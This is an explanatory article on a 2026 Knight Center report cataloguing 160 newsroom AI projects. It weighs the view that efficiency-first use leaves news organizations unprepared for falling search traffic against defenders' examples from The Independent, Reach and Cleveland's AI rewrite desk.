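# The Knight Center Report on What Newsrooms Built with AI, 2022–2025

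## What the Knight Center report is and what it found

*The News + AI Field Report: What News Organizations Built with AI, 2022–2025* is Djordje Padejski's catalogue of 160 AI projects at 101 news organizations. Arizona State University's Knight Center for the Future of News published it in October 2026. Its main finding is that between late 2022 and the end of 2025, news organizations used AI mostly to do their existing work faster. In the executive summary, the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, Padejski calls this pattern "efficiency-first" and warns that it may leave the industry unprepared for a deeper disruption that is already changing how people find news.

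The period begins with ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that introduced generative AI to the general public in late 2022. Padejski finds that the number of AI projects newsrooms have made public rose quickly throughout the three years, but does not find a fundamental change in how journalists produce the news, how it reaches people or who pays for it. Newsrooms worry most about what AI will do to their business, yet they have built the least to deal with that problem.

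### The center behind the report

Padejski is a journalism scholar and media innovation specialist, according to *After 3 years of AI in newsrooms, what has changed?*, an article in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher. The byline is an Arizona State University writer's, so the article amounts to the university's own account of the work.

The center is part of the university's journalism school, the Walter Cronkite School of Journalism and Mass Communication. The Knight Foundation and the ASU Foundation fund it. According to ASU News' *New report spotlights real-world strategies for rebuilding local news* (2025), the center opened in July 2025, and its first report was Leonard Downie Jr.'s study of how nonprofits, philanthropists and universities are trying to revive local coverage. A later report, *Nodes and Networks*, sorts American news organizations into nine groups by who governs them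 and argues that governance predicts survival better than size, platform or subject.

On its website, the Knight Center for the Future of News describes the news industry's business models as fragile or broken and calls for speed and bold experimentation. It has also published a plan for the 2026–2027 academic year that covers research and projects under way and in preparation. The center's executive director, Andy Pergam, says the larger goal is to transform audiences, business models and storytelling.

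In January 2026 the center brought nearly 200 invited leaders from journalism, technology and education to an event on AI, co-hosted by NEWSWELL, the university's nonprofit for small and midsize local newsrooms. Beforehand, NEWSWELL's director, Nicole Carroll, said in ASU News' *How ASU is leading the national conversation on journalism and AI* that many news organizations were using AI for efficiency, and that one aim of the event was to get beyond this and change business models. The Field Report, published nine months after she said this, reached roughly the same conclusion. This is no reason to doubt Padejski's count, but it helps explain why the summary presents a catalogue full of working tools as something of a disappointment.

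The Field Report is easy to credit to the wrong organization because the Knight name is common in American journalism. Three other organizations with that name did not produce it. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation is a philanthropy. Besides backing the center, it was one of 22 original donors to Press Forward, a nonprofit that has put nearly $600 million into journalism organizations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). The Pew-Knight Initiative studies news audiences and publishes through the Pew Research Center; a recent example appears in Pew's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs*. The Knight Center for Journalism in the Americas is at the University of Texas at Austin.

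### What generative AI does in a newsroom

Generative AI is software that produces text, sound or images on request. The kind that produces text runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. This lets it condense, rephrase, translate or continue whatever a user gives it. Its best-known fault, called hallucination, is that it can produce false statements, because a likely sentence is not always true.

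Most newsroom uses of AI are mundane. The simplest is transcription, which turns recorded interviews into text. Digiday's *Publishers apply AI to streamline tasks and improve audience experience* reports that in a late 2025 survey of 40 publishing professionals, 53% said their companies used AI for voice-to-text work. Translation is nearly as simple. Dow Jones built a service that translates English-language articles into Korean, and later added Japanese, German, French and Arabic. The company's Ingrid Verschuren told Digiday that human translation always leaves a gap between the English version and the others, and that machine translation shortens it considerably.

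Summarizing and drafting are closer to what readers think of as journalism. In early 2025, The Independent, a British news site, launched Bulletin, a website and app that carry AI-shortened versions of its articles, overseen by human editors. Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, has a drafting tool called Mantis Scribe. Reach's chief content officer, David Higgerson, described a trial of the tool in Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. Staff gave it a 35-page planning document about demolishing a mill. A line on page 33 said that the café at the entrance would go too. The tool wrote a ten-paragraph first draft and flagged the café at the top.

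The Independent converted its 40-year archive into a form that an AI system can search by meaning instead of by the words a person types. Such systems generally turn each article into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects, and then do the same with the question. A search for a rail strike can then find an old story about a train drivers' walkout. The Independent also added an AI agent that uses the archive to tell a reporter when the paper has covered a subject before and to offer background, which the reporter can use or ignore.

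Much of the argument about AI in news depends on who sees the output first. An in-house tool, such as Mantis Scribe, is one that only staff use, so a person can check its output before publication. A reader-facing tool, such as a news chatbot, shows its output directly to the public. The term "in-house" can mislead because publishers also use it for software that their own engineers write. Business Insider's chief technology officer, Harry Hope, prefers to have the company's own engineers build anything that affects readers. Such a product is in-house in the second sense but also reader-facing. Bulletin is a borderline case because its readers see AI summaries that editors oversee.

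Half of the 40 people in that survey said their companies used AI only internally, and 38% said both internally and to create content, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*. The sample is small, but the split is consistent with what Padejski found.

### How Padejski built the catalogue

The Field Report counts projects, but the summary doesn't define the term and applies it to things as different as a news chatbot and a monitor for public meetings. The total ignores size, so a translation service in half a dozen languages would count the same as a quiz that a small team tried out. The report lists 160 projects at 101 organizations, an average of about 1.6 each, which suggests that many of these newsrooms have only one entry. Padejski also used interviews, and most of the summary's information about newsrooms' worries comes from them.

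The center released the full dataset with the study as an online database, where anyone can search and filter the 160 projects and read a profile of each. In *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms*, a commentary published within days of the first coverage, Ben Werdmuller (2026) recommends the database as a starting point for exploring the material.

In the executive summary, Padejski does not explain how a project qualified for the catalogue, or give the number of projects in each category, the number begun each year or the number of people interviewed. Padejski describes the key quantities there in words. Routine production work "dominates", tools that treat journalism as a public utility are "a minority", and "relatively few" projects concern revenue. Readers can tell which categories are larger, but not by how much. Padejski also gives no figures there for the rapid growth from year to year,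 which is growth in what newsrooms chose to disclose and may differ from growth in what they did.

Padejski calls the work one of the first systematic catalogues of its kind, and that modest claim is about right. Another database, Katya Gorchinskaya's J·Index, holds thousands of cases from 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*.

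### The six patterns

Padejski sorts the findings into six patterns. The summary illustrates them with types of projects but names no newsrooms, so the named examples here come from other published accounts and may not be among the 160.

The largest group of projects automates routine production work, including summaries, drafts, transcripts, translations, and small tasks between publishing steps. The Independent uses AI to add tags and search-engine descriptions to its stories. Reach uses Mantis Scribe to rewrite one story for several of its local sites, adjusting each version to its market. In 2025, Reuters experimented with using AI to produce a rough edit of a video so that staff could spend their time on the final cut. In each case, staff were already doing the work and now do it faster or do something else.

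Projects in the second pattern widen what a newsroom can cover. Padejski lists monitors for public meetings, tools for document analysis and investigative research, and systems that follow podcasts. MediaPost's *American Journalism Project Helps Newsrooms Get A Handle On AI* describes how Chalkbeat, which covers the New York City school system with two reporters, has used Local Lens, an AI-powered database of public meetings. The Reuters Institute's *JournalismAI Festival 2025* includes a project from CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, which built a database of public information about the state legislature that automatically flags anomalies as possible stories. Small newsrooms abroad have built similar tools. The ten case studies in Roy's *AI in the Newsroom* (2024) include Djinn, an AI-powered interface for data journalism from iTromsø in Norway.

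These two patterns can be hard to tell apart because they often use the same techniques. Transcribing an interview saves a reporter an hour or two, while transcribing every school board meeting in a city gives the reporter access to meetings that nobody from the newsroom attended. Telling the patterns apart requires judging what would have happened without the tool. For example, a reporter could have read the 35 pages of Reach's planning document and found the café on page 33, but it's unclear whether anyone at a busy local paper would have done so. If nobody would have, the tool made the reporting possible rather than just faster.

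Padejski's third pattern is a small group of experiments that treat journalism as a utility, something people use to settle practical matters. Examples in the summary include tools for property taxes, evictions and restaurant inspections, and others that answer questions on subjects like immigration. Agência Mural, a local news outlet in Brazil, built a tool that retrieves air-quality data, posts alerts on its website and sends messages to its WhatsApp community. An investigative outlet in Pennsylvania offered a chatbot with information on the 2024 general election, which the journalism institute RJI covered in its series *AI is here*. Padejski considers these projects an important sign of new ways for journalism to be valuable to people.

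The fourth pattern is about risk. In-house tools generally improve efficiency with little or no public exposure, while AI summaries and news chatbots have "proved far more vulnerable to errors and reputational damage", in Padejski's words. A transcription tool may well make as many mistakes as a chatbot, but an editor has the chance to catch them before publication, whereas a chatbot's mistakes reach readers directly under the newsroom's name. According to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, a news outlet's business depends on reliable, vetted information, so anything that seems to fall short of that can hurt the brand. The Washington Post faced this problem in December 2025, when it met pushback over a new AI rollout.

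The fifth pattern is that few of the projects deal with revenue, subscriptions or fundraising, even though Padejski's interviews turned up widespread anxiety about AI's effects on site traffic, audience behavior and the ways news organizations earn money. Carroll suggested advertisements that adapt to the reader, and messages aimed at likely donors or members. One initiative at the 2025 JournalismAI Festival was to become the first subscription product of any independent Cuban outlet, at a time when donors were cutting their funding. Unlike the other patterns, this one compares fears from the interviews with tools from the catalogue. Without the number of interviews, it is hard to know how widespread the anxiety was.

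The fifth pattern is the one readers are most likely to misquote. Padejski claims that newsrooms have built the least for the threat that worries them most. Werdmuller goes further, claiming that newsrooms rarely experiment with their business models without outside help from the American Journalism Project, which gives news organizations grants and runs AI programs for them. Werdmuller presents this as a finding of the study, but it does not appear in Padejski's summary. Werdmuller infers it from the number of business projects that came out of those programs. Counting projects can establish that there are few of them, but to show that newsrooms would not have built them unaided, someone has to know what those newsrooms would have done without the money.

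The last pattern is that journalists and small teams can now build prototypes and working tools quickly and cheaply. Padejski concludes that technical capacity no longer limits experimentation. The Beacon, a newsroom whose staff were fairly new to AI, tested an idea for news quizzes by building custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with written instructions instead of programming. Readers did not like the quizzes much, according to Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI*, but the exercise led the staff to test other interactive features. A newsroom can afford for such a cheap experiment to fail. The Lenfest Institute's *A front-row view of generative AI at news organizations* also describes AI as getting easier for staff without technical training. Lower costs help newcomers too. Werdmuller notes that two 23-year-olds in Argentina used AI to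 make what became the country's most popular news app.

### Where the projects are

Padejski found that adoption is uneven and concentrated in large national outlets, well-funded organizations that began online, and some nonprofits. If almost anyone can now build a tool, one might expect adoption to be spread more evenly.

Large organizations may have an advantage partly because they have people to do the work that remains after a prototype is built, such as checking the output, fixing the tool when it breaks and persuading colleagues to use it. The New York Times has an eight-person AI team that works with reporters on particular stories and builds tools for the rest of the newsroom. Forbes set up a 24-person department in 2025 for AI and other areas of growth. Chalkbeat has two reporters to cover New York's schools. Padejski addresses the summary to leaders who must decide where to use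 "limited organizational capacity", which seems to remain scarce even when software is easy to build. Large outlets probably also announce their projects more often than small ones do, which alone would tilt any catalogue of public projects toward them.

Padejski writes that the most prominent projects in the catalogue apply AI to a specific journalistic problem and do not necessarily use the most advanced technology. Size has not determined which projects stand out, either.

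## The view that faster production leaves news organizations unprepared

In the Cronkite School summary, Padejski warns about efficiency-first use in a single sentence and does not explain why working faster would leave a newsroom unprepared. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct because many people in the industry share it. More and more readers put their questions to an AI system, and those who are satisfied with the answer have no reason to open the article behind it, so fewer people reach news sites. Those sites depend on visits because each page view earns a little advertising money and hardly anyone subscribes to a site they have never seen. Using AI to produce the same articles in half the time cuts a newsroom's costs but does not bring back the readers it lost.

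The worry predates the Field Report. *How news organizations should overhaul their operations* (Kahn, March 2025) reported fears that news organizations were not changing fast or far enough to meet the threat to their business model.

The first step of the argument, that people get answers from AI, is true in general but less certain for news. *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, but presumably most of those prompts have nothing to do with the news. The 2025 Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, found that about 15% of people under 25 used generative AI to get news, according to an Agence France-Presse story on SpaceDaily. That is a large share for a technology less than three years old, but still a minority.

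AI answers also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. Google now puts AI Overviews, which are short machine-written summaries, above many of its search results. In May 2025 it launched AI Mode in the United States, a version of search with fewer links to original sources. FIPP (2025), a trade body for magazine publishers, noted that in Press Gazette's tests AI Mode often didn't credit the original reporter. If AI answers are keeping readers away from news sites, visits from Google should fall first.

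### Measured falls and forecasts

For most of the past 20 years, search engines have been among the largest sources of referral traffic, which is visits that reach a news site through a link on another service. The broadest recent measurement, in the Reuters Institute's January 2026 trends report, uses data on more than 2,500 news sites from Chartbeat, a company that tracks audiences for publishers. Visits to those sites from Google search fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025.

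The same report includes a forecast that people often quote alongside the first number. The institute surveyed 280 news executives in 51 countries, and on average they expected search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. The executives know their own sites well but have no special knowledge of what Google will do. If their forecast is right and starts from the already reduced level, a site that had 100 search visits in November 2024 and 67 a year later would have about 38 three years after that.

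The comparison probably overstates the decline because it starts in November 2024, when the US presidential election made interest in news unusually high. Chartbeat's counts also don't show why visits fell. Google often changes how it ranks pages, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with AI. Still, an election effect would have to be very large to explain the loss of a third of all search visits across thousands of sites in many countries.

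Smaller pieces of evidence support this. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero*, a study of relations between publishers and technology companies, reported in May 2025 that many publishers were getting far fewer visits from search. Staff at Poynter, a journalism training institute, found double-digit losses in their site's normal daily traffic, almost all of it from search. Poynter is only one site, but its losses match what its staff were hearing from other news organizations.

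So far, few readers who leave Google for a chatbot click on the chatbot's links. The Tow Center cites a February 2025 report by TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI firms, which found that AI search bots drive 95.7% less click-through traffic than traditional Google search, or about 43 visitors for every 1,000 that Google would have sent. TollBit has a commercial interest in getting publishers to look for other ways to earn money from AI companies, but audience data from Comscore and Similarweb also showed that AI platforms contributed a negligible share of visits to news sites.

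The Tow Center also cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain, published the same month, which found that 80% of consumers rely on AI summaries or search page previews, without clicking through, at least 40% of the time. This does not mean that 80% of searches end without a click. If everyone searched equally often, the minimum would be about 32%. The survey also covers searches of every kind, and search pages showed previews long before they showed AI summaries.

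Search visits to news sites fell sharply in 2025, and visits from AI services have not made up for the loss. It is harder to establish how much of the fall is due to AI. The executives in the Reuters Institute's survey evidently expect the fall to continue, yet 97% of them rated back-end automation (AI tools that readers never see) as important. Padejski worries about a combination close to this one.

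### How large a saving would make up for the loss

Whether the savings from cheaper production can make up for the losses depends on the size of each. A hypothetical news site takes in $10 million a year and spends all of it. It earns $5 million from advertising, $4 million from subscriptions, and $1 million from events and other sources. The site gets 45% of its visits from search. These numbers, like most of those that follow, are invented.

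Now a third of the search visits disappear. The site loses 15% of all its visits, and if advertising falls in proportion, it loses $750,000 a year. Subscription revenue falls more slowly. Suppose a quarter of subscribers, worth $1 million, cancel every year, and the site normally replaces them all. With 15% fewer visitors, it finds 15% fewer new subscribers, so it replaces only $850,000 of the $1 million. That shortfall recurs every year. By the third year, subscriptions bring in about $350,000 less than before, even if search traffic never falls again.

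The example uses one real number, the 32.5% of publishers' total spending that goes to editorial work and content production. It comes from a report by WAN-IFRA, the global association of news publishers, cited by Heimgartner (2026) in *The time waste economy*. For this site the share is $3.25 million, and any saving from faster production has to come out of that amount. The table compares the site with an otherwise identical one that gets only 15% of its visits from search.

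| | 45% of visits from search | 15% of visits from search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all visits lost | 15% | 5% |
| Revenue lost in the first year | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Production saving needed in the first year | 28% | 9% |
| Revenue lost in the third year | $1.1 million | $370,000 |
| Production saving needed in the third year | 34% | 11% |

If the tasks AI speeds up, such as transcription, translation and tagging, account for a fifth of production spending, and AI halves their cost, each site would save $325,000. At the first site, this would cover a little over a third of the first year's loss. At the second, it would cover all of the first year's loss and most of the third's.

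Even this assumes that the site spends less. A reporter who saves five hours a week on transcripts still draws the same salary, so the site gains financially only if it employs fewer people, hires fewer freelancers or puts the hours into something that earns revenue. The last possibility is the best answer to the argument, because a newsroom could use the time for work that readers will pay for. But then the new work, rather than the time saved, rescues the business, and somebody has to decide to do it.

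Cheaper production can repair some of the damage, so the strongest form of the warning, that it repairs none, goes a bit too far. A saving of $325,000 would be very welcome at either site, but it is much smaller than the loss that a publisher relying heavily on search has to make up.

### Which outlets lose the most

The two imaginary sites differ only in where their visitors come from, and real outlets differ at least as much. Search visitors fell by an average of a third across 2,500 sites, but some of those sites may have lost most of their search visitors and others hardly any.

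Subject matter seems to make a large difference. In the Reuters Institute's report, publishers that depend on lifestyle content said AI Overviews had particularly affected them. Visits to breaking news, however, rose 103% across Google's services, according to one industry figure. That figure covers more than search, so it is not directly comparable with Chartbeat's, but the contrast makes sense. A summary can answer a lasting question such as how long to roast a chicken, but an hour after a bridge collapses there is little to summarize yet, and people want to keep reading as more becomes known.

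Outlets also differ in how many readers come to them directly. The Tow Center describes a shift that began before generative AI, when publishers that had chased audiences on Facebook and other platforms concluded that this had been a mistake and turned to newsletters, podcasts, apps and their own home pages. Facebook proved them right when it moved resources away from its news products in 2022 and blocked news in Canada in 2023. A publisher whose readers open its newsletter every morning is much less vulnerable to a change at Google.

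Some people expect local outlets to do well for similar reasons. In *Google Zero comes for Google*, Kennedy recalls the slogan of an early group of neighborhood news sites, "Local Doesn't Scale", and argues that community publishers can survive and even thrive in the AI era. Kennedy doesn't offer traffic data to support this. The argument is plausible where nobody else covers the town council, since an AI system can't summarize reporting that doesn't exist, but it is weaker for a local site that fills its pages with weather and recipes.

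A loyal audience is only a partial defense, however. Subscribers cancel, move away and die, and a publisher has to find new ones somewhere. One person who had worked on both sides told the Tow Center that publishers could not avoid the platforms because the audiences are there. In the example above, the drop in subscriptions came entirely from people who never arrived. An outlet with many direct readers would see the same effect, but later and less sharply.

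Padejski's warning is therefore most convincing for outlets that depend on search traffic and publish a lot of material that AI can easily summarize. For a newsletter business with a few thousand committed subscribers, using AI mainly to save time may be sensible.

### When everyone can produce cheaply

The example also left out competitors, who can use the same tools. Dietmar Schantin, a consultant who advises newsrooms on strategy, thinks this kind of saving may do harm. In Editor and Publisher's *Are newsrooms using AI to solve the wrong problem?*, from December 2026, he argues that publishers risk a fundamental mistake if they use AI to make more content at lower cost instead of reinventing how they create value, and that AI could then speed up journalism's business crisis.

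This claim is stronger than Padejski's criticism of what newsrooms have not done, because Schantin thinks that what they are doing could make matters worse. The most likely mechanism is oversupply. Readers have limited time, so if every publisher doubles its output, the average article gets fewer readers and the advertising next to it earns less. This requires publishers to use their savings to publish more. Some projects of the kind Padejski describes do increase output, such as Reach's tool for rewriting one story for several local sites, but transcribing interviews does not, at least not directly.

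Newcomers can flood the market with stories even if established publishers hold back. *Judgment Call* (Chua, 2026) describes AlaskaNews.com, a site staffed essentially by AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. One agent, Walter, does most of the work, turning public documents, filings, videos and announcements into stories, most of which go online without human review. An Alaskan newspaper that halves the cost of rewriting official announcements still has a competitor that does it for almost nothing.

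The Straits Times' opinion piece for World News Day, *AI and the latest, most existential opportunity to lay down journalism’s role*, similarly argues that machines will inevitably replace journalists if newsrooms treat news as a commodity and judge it mainly by speed, scale and low cost. The essay *Beyond the Artifact* argues that publishers need to grow by selling something people couldn't get before, and that making the same thing more cheaply won't achieve this.

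Heimgartner, a Swiss media executive, objects less to efficiency than to automating work that nobody should be doing. Heimgartner argues that the media industry has plenty of content but produces too little that readers value, and that automating an inefficient process merely "scales whatever already exists". Every newsroom knows formats that attract clicks but never lead to a subscription, and Heimgartner would stop producing some of them and use AI to help decide where money and people should go. The industry still seems far from this. The essay reports that 93% of publishers have made AI and automation their top investment priority, while 46.2% still describe their AI maturity as "emergent".

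Critics who call newsrooms unprepared have different failings in mind. In July 2026, WAN-IFRA and FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consulting arm, published a survey with 448 responses from newsrooms in 86 countries. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the results. FT Strategies' director, Lisa MacLeod, concluded that newsrooms are "not well prepared for a disrupted future". Like Schantin, she criticizes newsrooms that keep chasing reach. But much of the survey is about barriers to adoption, such as missing skills and skeptical staff, and its recommendations include more training and more AI specialists. A newsroom could follow all of that advice and still use AI only to work faster. FT Strategies sells advice on AI, and Press Gazette ran the article as partner content.

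### AI between the news and its readers

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Tow-Knight Center for Journalism Futures at the City University of New York. Its executive director is Gina Chua, a former executive editor of Reuters, according to Nieman Reports' *How can we have the best of machines*. In October 2026, Chua and Adiel Kaplan published *The Three-Layer Cake*, a 16-page report based on a year of workshops, experiments and private discussions. Their summary in the newsletter *Report Card* (Chua and Kaplan, 2026) begins with the premise that AI will stand between news and its readers "whether we like it or not".

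The cake shows how information will travel. At the creation layer, reporters and others gather facts and produce accounts of them. At the synthesis layer, AI systems combine material from many of these accounts. At the consumption layer, a person asks a question and gets an answer, for example from an assistant that knows their job and where their children go to school. Werdmuller (2026), in *News will be intermediated by AI. What's next?*, points out that most newsrooms are at the creation layer, where participants have the least leverage. Werdmuller took part in the discussions and read a draft, so this is a sympathetic reading.

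Newsrooms have little leverage there because the assistant learns about the reader and the newsroom does not. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Shuwei Fang recalls sitting on a flight next to an Orthodox priest who spent most of the journey talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Fang wondered which of the priest's needs the chatbot was serving, and then what it was learning about his wants and worries. Fang thinks people who work in news should find the second question more unsettling. A publisher that supplied a fact to that conversation would learn nothing about the priest.

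Chua argued in a talk at Harvard that a news organization that merely supplies facts, without a close relationship with its audience, will soon be out of the market because machines will do the job faster and more cheaply, according to *كيف نبني غرفة أخبار سيبرانية تجمع بين البشر والآلة؟*, Al Jazeera's Arabic account of the event. On this view, a newsroom that uses AI mainly for efficiency is getting better at the part of the business that is losing value.

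Chua and Kaplan think that AI could serve some communities better than news organizations ever did, and that newsrooms can find strategies to survive or even thrive. But they expect the most useful measures to require collective action outside individual newsrooms. In a second post, *Commons Ground*, Chua and Kaplan (2026) call for common standards for labeling information and agreed ways of sharing it so that its producers can be paid. A sports site could then share its coverage of school games with an education site, and each story would reach the readers of either site who wanted it. They argue that joint payment systems alone would not address the root of the problem. Aspen Digital notes that publishers mostly expect AI deals to bring in some money but not enough to change their business.

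The weak point, which Chua and Kaplan admit, is that none of this would help anyone's finances even after a year, and small newsrooms have few short-term reasons to take part. A newsroom acting in its own interest will guard its information and wall off its readers, and Chua says that anyone with a newsroom to protect would do the same. Chua and Kaplan hope that journalism support groups and funders will organize the work instead.

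If they are right, some business projects may be missing from Padejski's catalogue because newsrooms could not do them alone. Werdmuller reads the shortage as a sign that newsrooms stick to editorial innovation because it is comfortable. But no single newsroom can create an industry standard, so a catalogue of what individual newsrooms built would be unlikely to contain one.

The premise is still a prediction. The fall in search visits fits it, but the evidence so far shows AI taking over only part of the route between news and readers, and faster for some subjects than for others. *Your next reader may never land on your homepage* (Kunova, 2026) describes a report, based on four summits and around 140 experts, that also covers what demand for news will look like once AI assistants manage people's information needs. Broad agreement among people who attend such events shows that the idea is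 influential, but not how soon most readers will get their news this way.

### Dependence on the companies that supply the tools

Tow Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), by Felix Simon, raises a problem that would remain even if the savings were large. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which published the study, is separate from the Tow-Knight Center. Simon interviewed 134 people at 35 news organizations in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with 36 outside experts. Efficiency was already a central reason for adopting AI. Simon found real gains in some tasks and called the overall change a "retooling" of the news, since organizations still had to gather information, reach audiences and make money. Padejski's finding nearly three years later is very similar.

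Simon's main concern was who supplies the tools. Large publishers could afford to develop some of their own AI, but most others, especially smaller ones, bought it from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Once a newsroom has arranged its work around a supplier's system, it is difficult to leave, and the supplier can raise its prices or lose interest in the product. Publishers' use of these systems sometimes also helps improve them. Simon also reported the fear that AI-enhanced search would give people short answers and keep them from visiting news sites. Google can therefore supply a newsroom with AI while its search pages compete for the same readers.

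Simon did most of the study's interviews between July 2021 and December 2022, before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it. The sample includes no local news organizations, and Simon does not claim that the findings apply generally. One finding is also out of date, because Simon gave the high cost of custom AI as a reason for relying on outside companies, and Padejski finds that small teams can now build tools cheaply.

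That change has not removed the dependence, because many of the cheap tools run on models the newsroom doesn't own. The Beacon could test its quizzes quickly because OpenAI had already built ChatGPT. Publishers have been in this position before. One news executive told the Tow Center, for *Journalism Zero*, that publishers had built audiences in spaces they were in effect renting, until the landlord evicted them. The imaginary site's $325,000 in yearly savings also depends on what its AI supplier decides to charge.

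## The view that efficiency is worth having, and what it has delivered

Defenders of efficiency-first use generally accept that the news business is in trouble, and see that as the reason to start with routine work. Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, report that the newsroom of the Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, has shrunk from about 400 employees in the late 1990s to 71. The paper closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. Its editor can't afford to replace the lost reporters, but may recover some of their hours if software transcribes meetings and types up press releases. "If AI can do part of our job, then why not let it," asks the editor, Chris Quinn.

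Ramachandran, Reuters' chief technology officer, makes a similar case in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, writing that generative AI cuts tasks such as translating a story into Japanese from hours to seconds, which leaves room for higher-value work.

The defenders also have a point that most of what the critics want, such as new products and closer relationships with readers, costs money before it earns any. An outlet that can't cover this year's costs won't last long enough to reinvent itself. Christian Broughton, The Independent's chief executive, said AI's purpose there was "to make the economics of investing in exceptional journalism work again", according to Digiday's *Social commerce edges past SEO at The Independent for the first time*.

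This is a reasonable reply to Padejski's warning. The hypothetical site that saved $325,000 a year would still lose money, but it would have longer to find another source of income. The reply works only if the tools still save time after someone has checked their output, and if the time or money saved goes into something worthwhile.

### How two production tools work

Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's website, has run an "AI rewrite desk" since January 2026. The name comes from the old newsroom practice of having reporters phone in their notes for a colleague in the office to write up. Now reporters send typed notes and quotes to an editor called a rewrite specialist, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The paper's owner, Advance Local, supplies the tool.

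The model predicts likely words, so giving it the notes makes the draft likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it. The specialist therefore checks and edits the draft, then returns it to the reporter for a final review. *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the staff have found AI is most likely to get quotes wrong. This may be because the model is used to rephrase the notes, and quotes are the only part it must leave unchanged.

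Reach's Mantis Scribe can start from a document instead of a reporter's notes, so the software also selects what goes at the top. In the trial with the mill, it put the café there. Reach posted the news on a local Facebook page, which is how the woman who runs the café found out, David Higgerson said at the event that Press Gazette covered. Higgerson stressed that the journalist controls what Reach publishes. But if nobody phoned her before the story ran, Reach skipped a step that the software is supposed to make time for.

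An archive search such as The Independent's represents the meaning of text as lists of numbers, called vectors, and typically stores one vector for each passage of an article. When a journalist starts a new story, the system converts the draft too and looks for the closest stored vectors.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, standing roughly for transport, labor disputes and food. (Real systems use hundreds or thousands, and the individual numbers have no such neat meaning.) A new draft about a rail strike might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), an old story about a train drivers' walkout (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a review of a station café (0.8, 0, 0.6). A common way to compare two lists is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

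- Draft and walkout: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Draft and café review: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48

Identical lists score 1, and the walkout scores close to that even if the old story never uses the words "rail" or "strike". A language model can then turn the best matches into background for the journalist. The score measures only similarity of meaning, so an old story that turned out to be wrong will match as well as one that was right. The journalist still has to know, or find out, which it was.

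### What The Independent and Reach report

Broughton claims that editors who use The Independent's AI tools are "six times" as economically productive as colleagues in comparable roles who don't. Neither Digiday nor Press Gazette reports how he measured this. If he means revenue per editor, the comparison probably overstates the effect of the tools. The Independent has built a new live news team of more than 15 people around them, and live news can attract many visits with or without AI. The team also has new workflows and a new editor in charge, so even a real sixfold difference would not be due to the software alone.

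The company's accounts are firmer evidence, but they measure revenue and profit rather than efficiency. *Independent doubles revenue in six years to reach £55m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that revenue rose 4% in 2025 to £55.1 million and pre-tax profit rose 9% to £3.5 million. AI brought in 7% of that revenue, or nearly £4 million. Much of this seems to come from Bulletin, a service that gives readers AI-shortened articles, rather than from faster production. Bulletin runs on Google's Gemini and has earned "millions in revenue" since April 2025, according to Newsworks, the marketing body for British national newspapers. By the first half of 2026, AI projects brought in 10% of revenue, with Bulletin playing a major part, the company said in InPublishing's *Independent Media reports first half of the financial year*.

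According to the same statement, revenue was £53.2 million in 2024, so it grew by about £1.9 million in 2025. If AI earned next to nothing in 2024, revenue from the rest of the business must have fallen by about £2 million, and AI revenue more than made up for the decline. That supports Broughton's view that AI can help pay for journalism, although it did so by giving the company something new to sell.

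Broughton said that automating tags and search descriptions freed resources at The Independent for long investigations, such as an eight-part podcast about the SAS, the British special forces regiment. The company has 368 staff, up from 332 in 2024. Some of the increase may have come with The Standard's website, which it took over in April 2026, but the company clearly hasn't used AI to shrink its staff.

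Reach's earlier tool, Guten, cut a production task from nine minutes to 90 seconds, according to a company figure in an October 2024 WAN-IFRA article. A journalist on one of Reach's national titles told Press Gazette that Guten had "certainly saved time" and was extremely useful in the company's "ever-shrinking teams". The journalist added that the output was largely fine, but that someone had to rewrite or re-edit it when the tool got a headline completely wrong or missed the story. Another staff member recalled a caption that described a couple in a photograph as a "plate of eggs and beans".

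### An extra day a week in Cleveland

Quinn says the rewrite desk gives each reporter the equivalent of an extra workday a week by taking over the writing. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories as before and spend the extra day in the field. She gave the example of Hannah Drown, who covers rural Lorain County, where the state had been quietly assembling farmland to attract industry. Because the desk handled drafts, Drown could sit at farmers' kitchen tables and hear what the land meant to them.

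If the extra day is real, it is what the defenders promise. But Quinn told Oremus and Nover that he now expects reporters in Lorain and two other suburban counties to file four stories a day with AI's help. His account and Atassi's could both be true if these reporters already filed nearly that many or if some of the stories are rewritten press releases. Even so, a reporter who files 20 stories a week has few free hours to sit with people at their kitchen tables.

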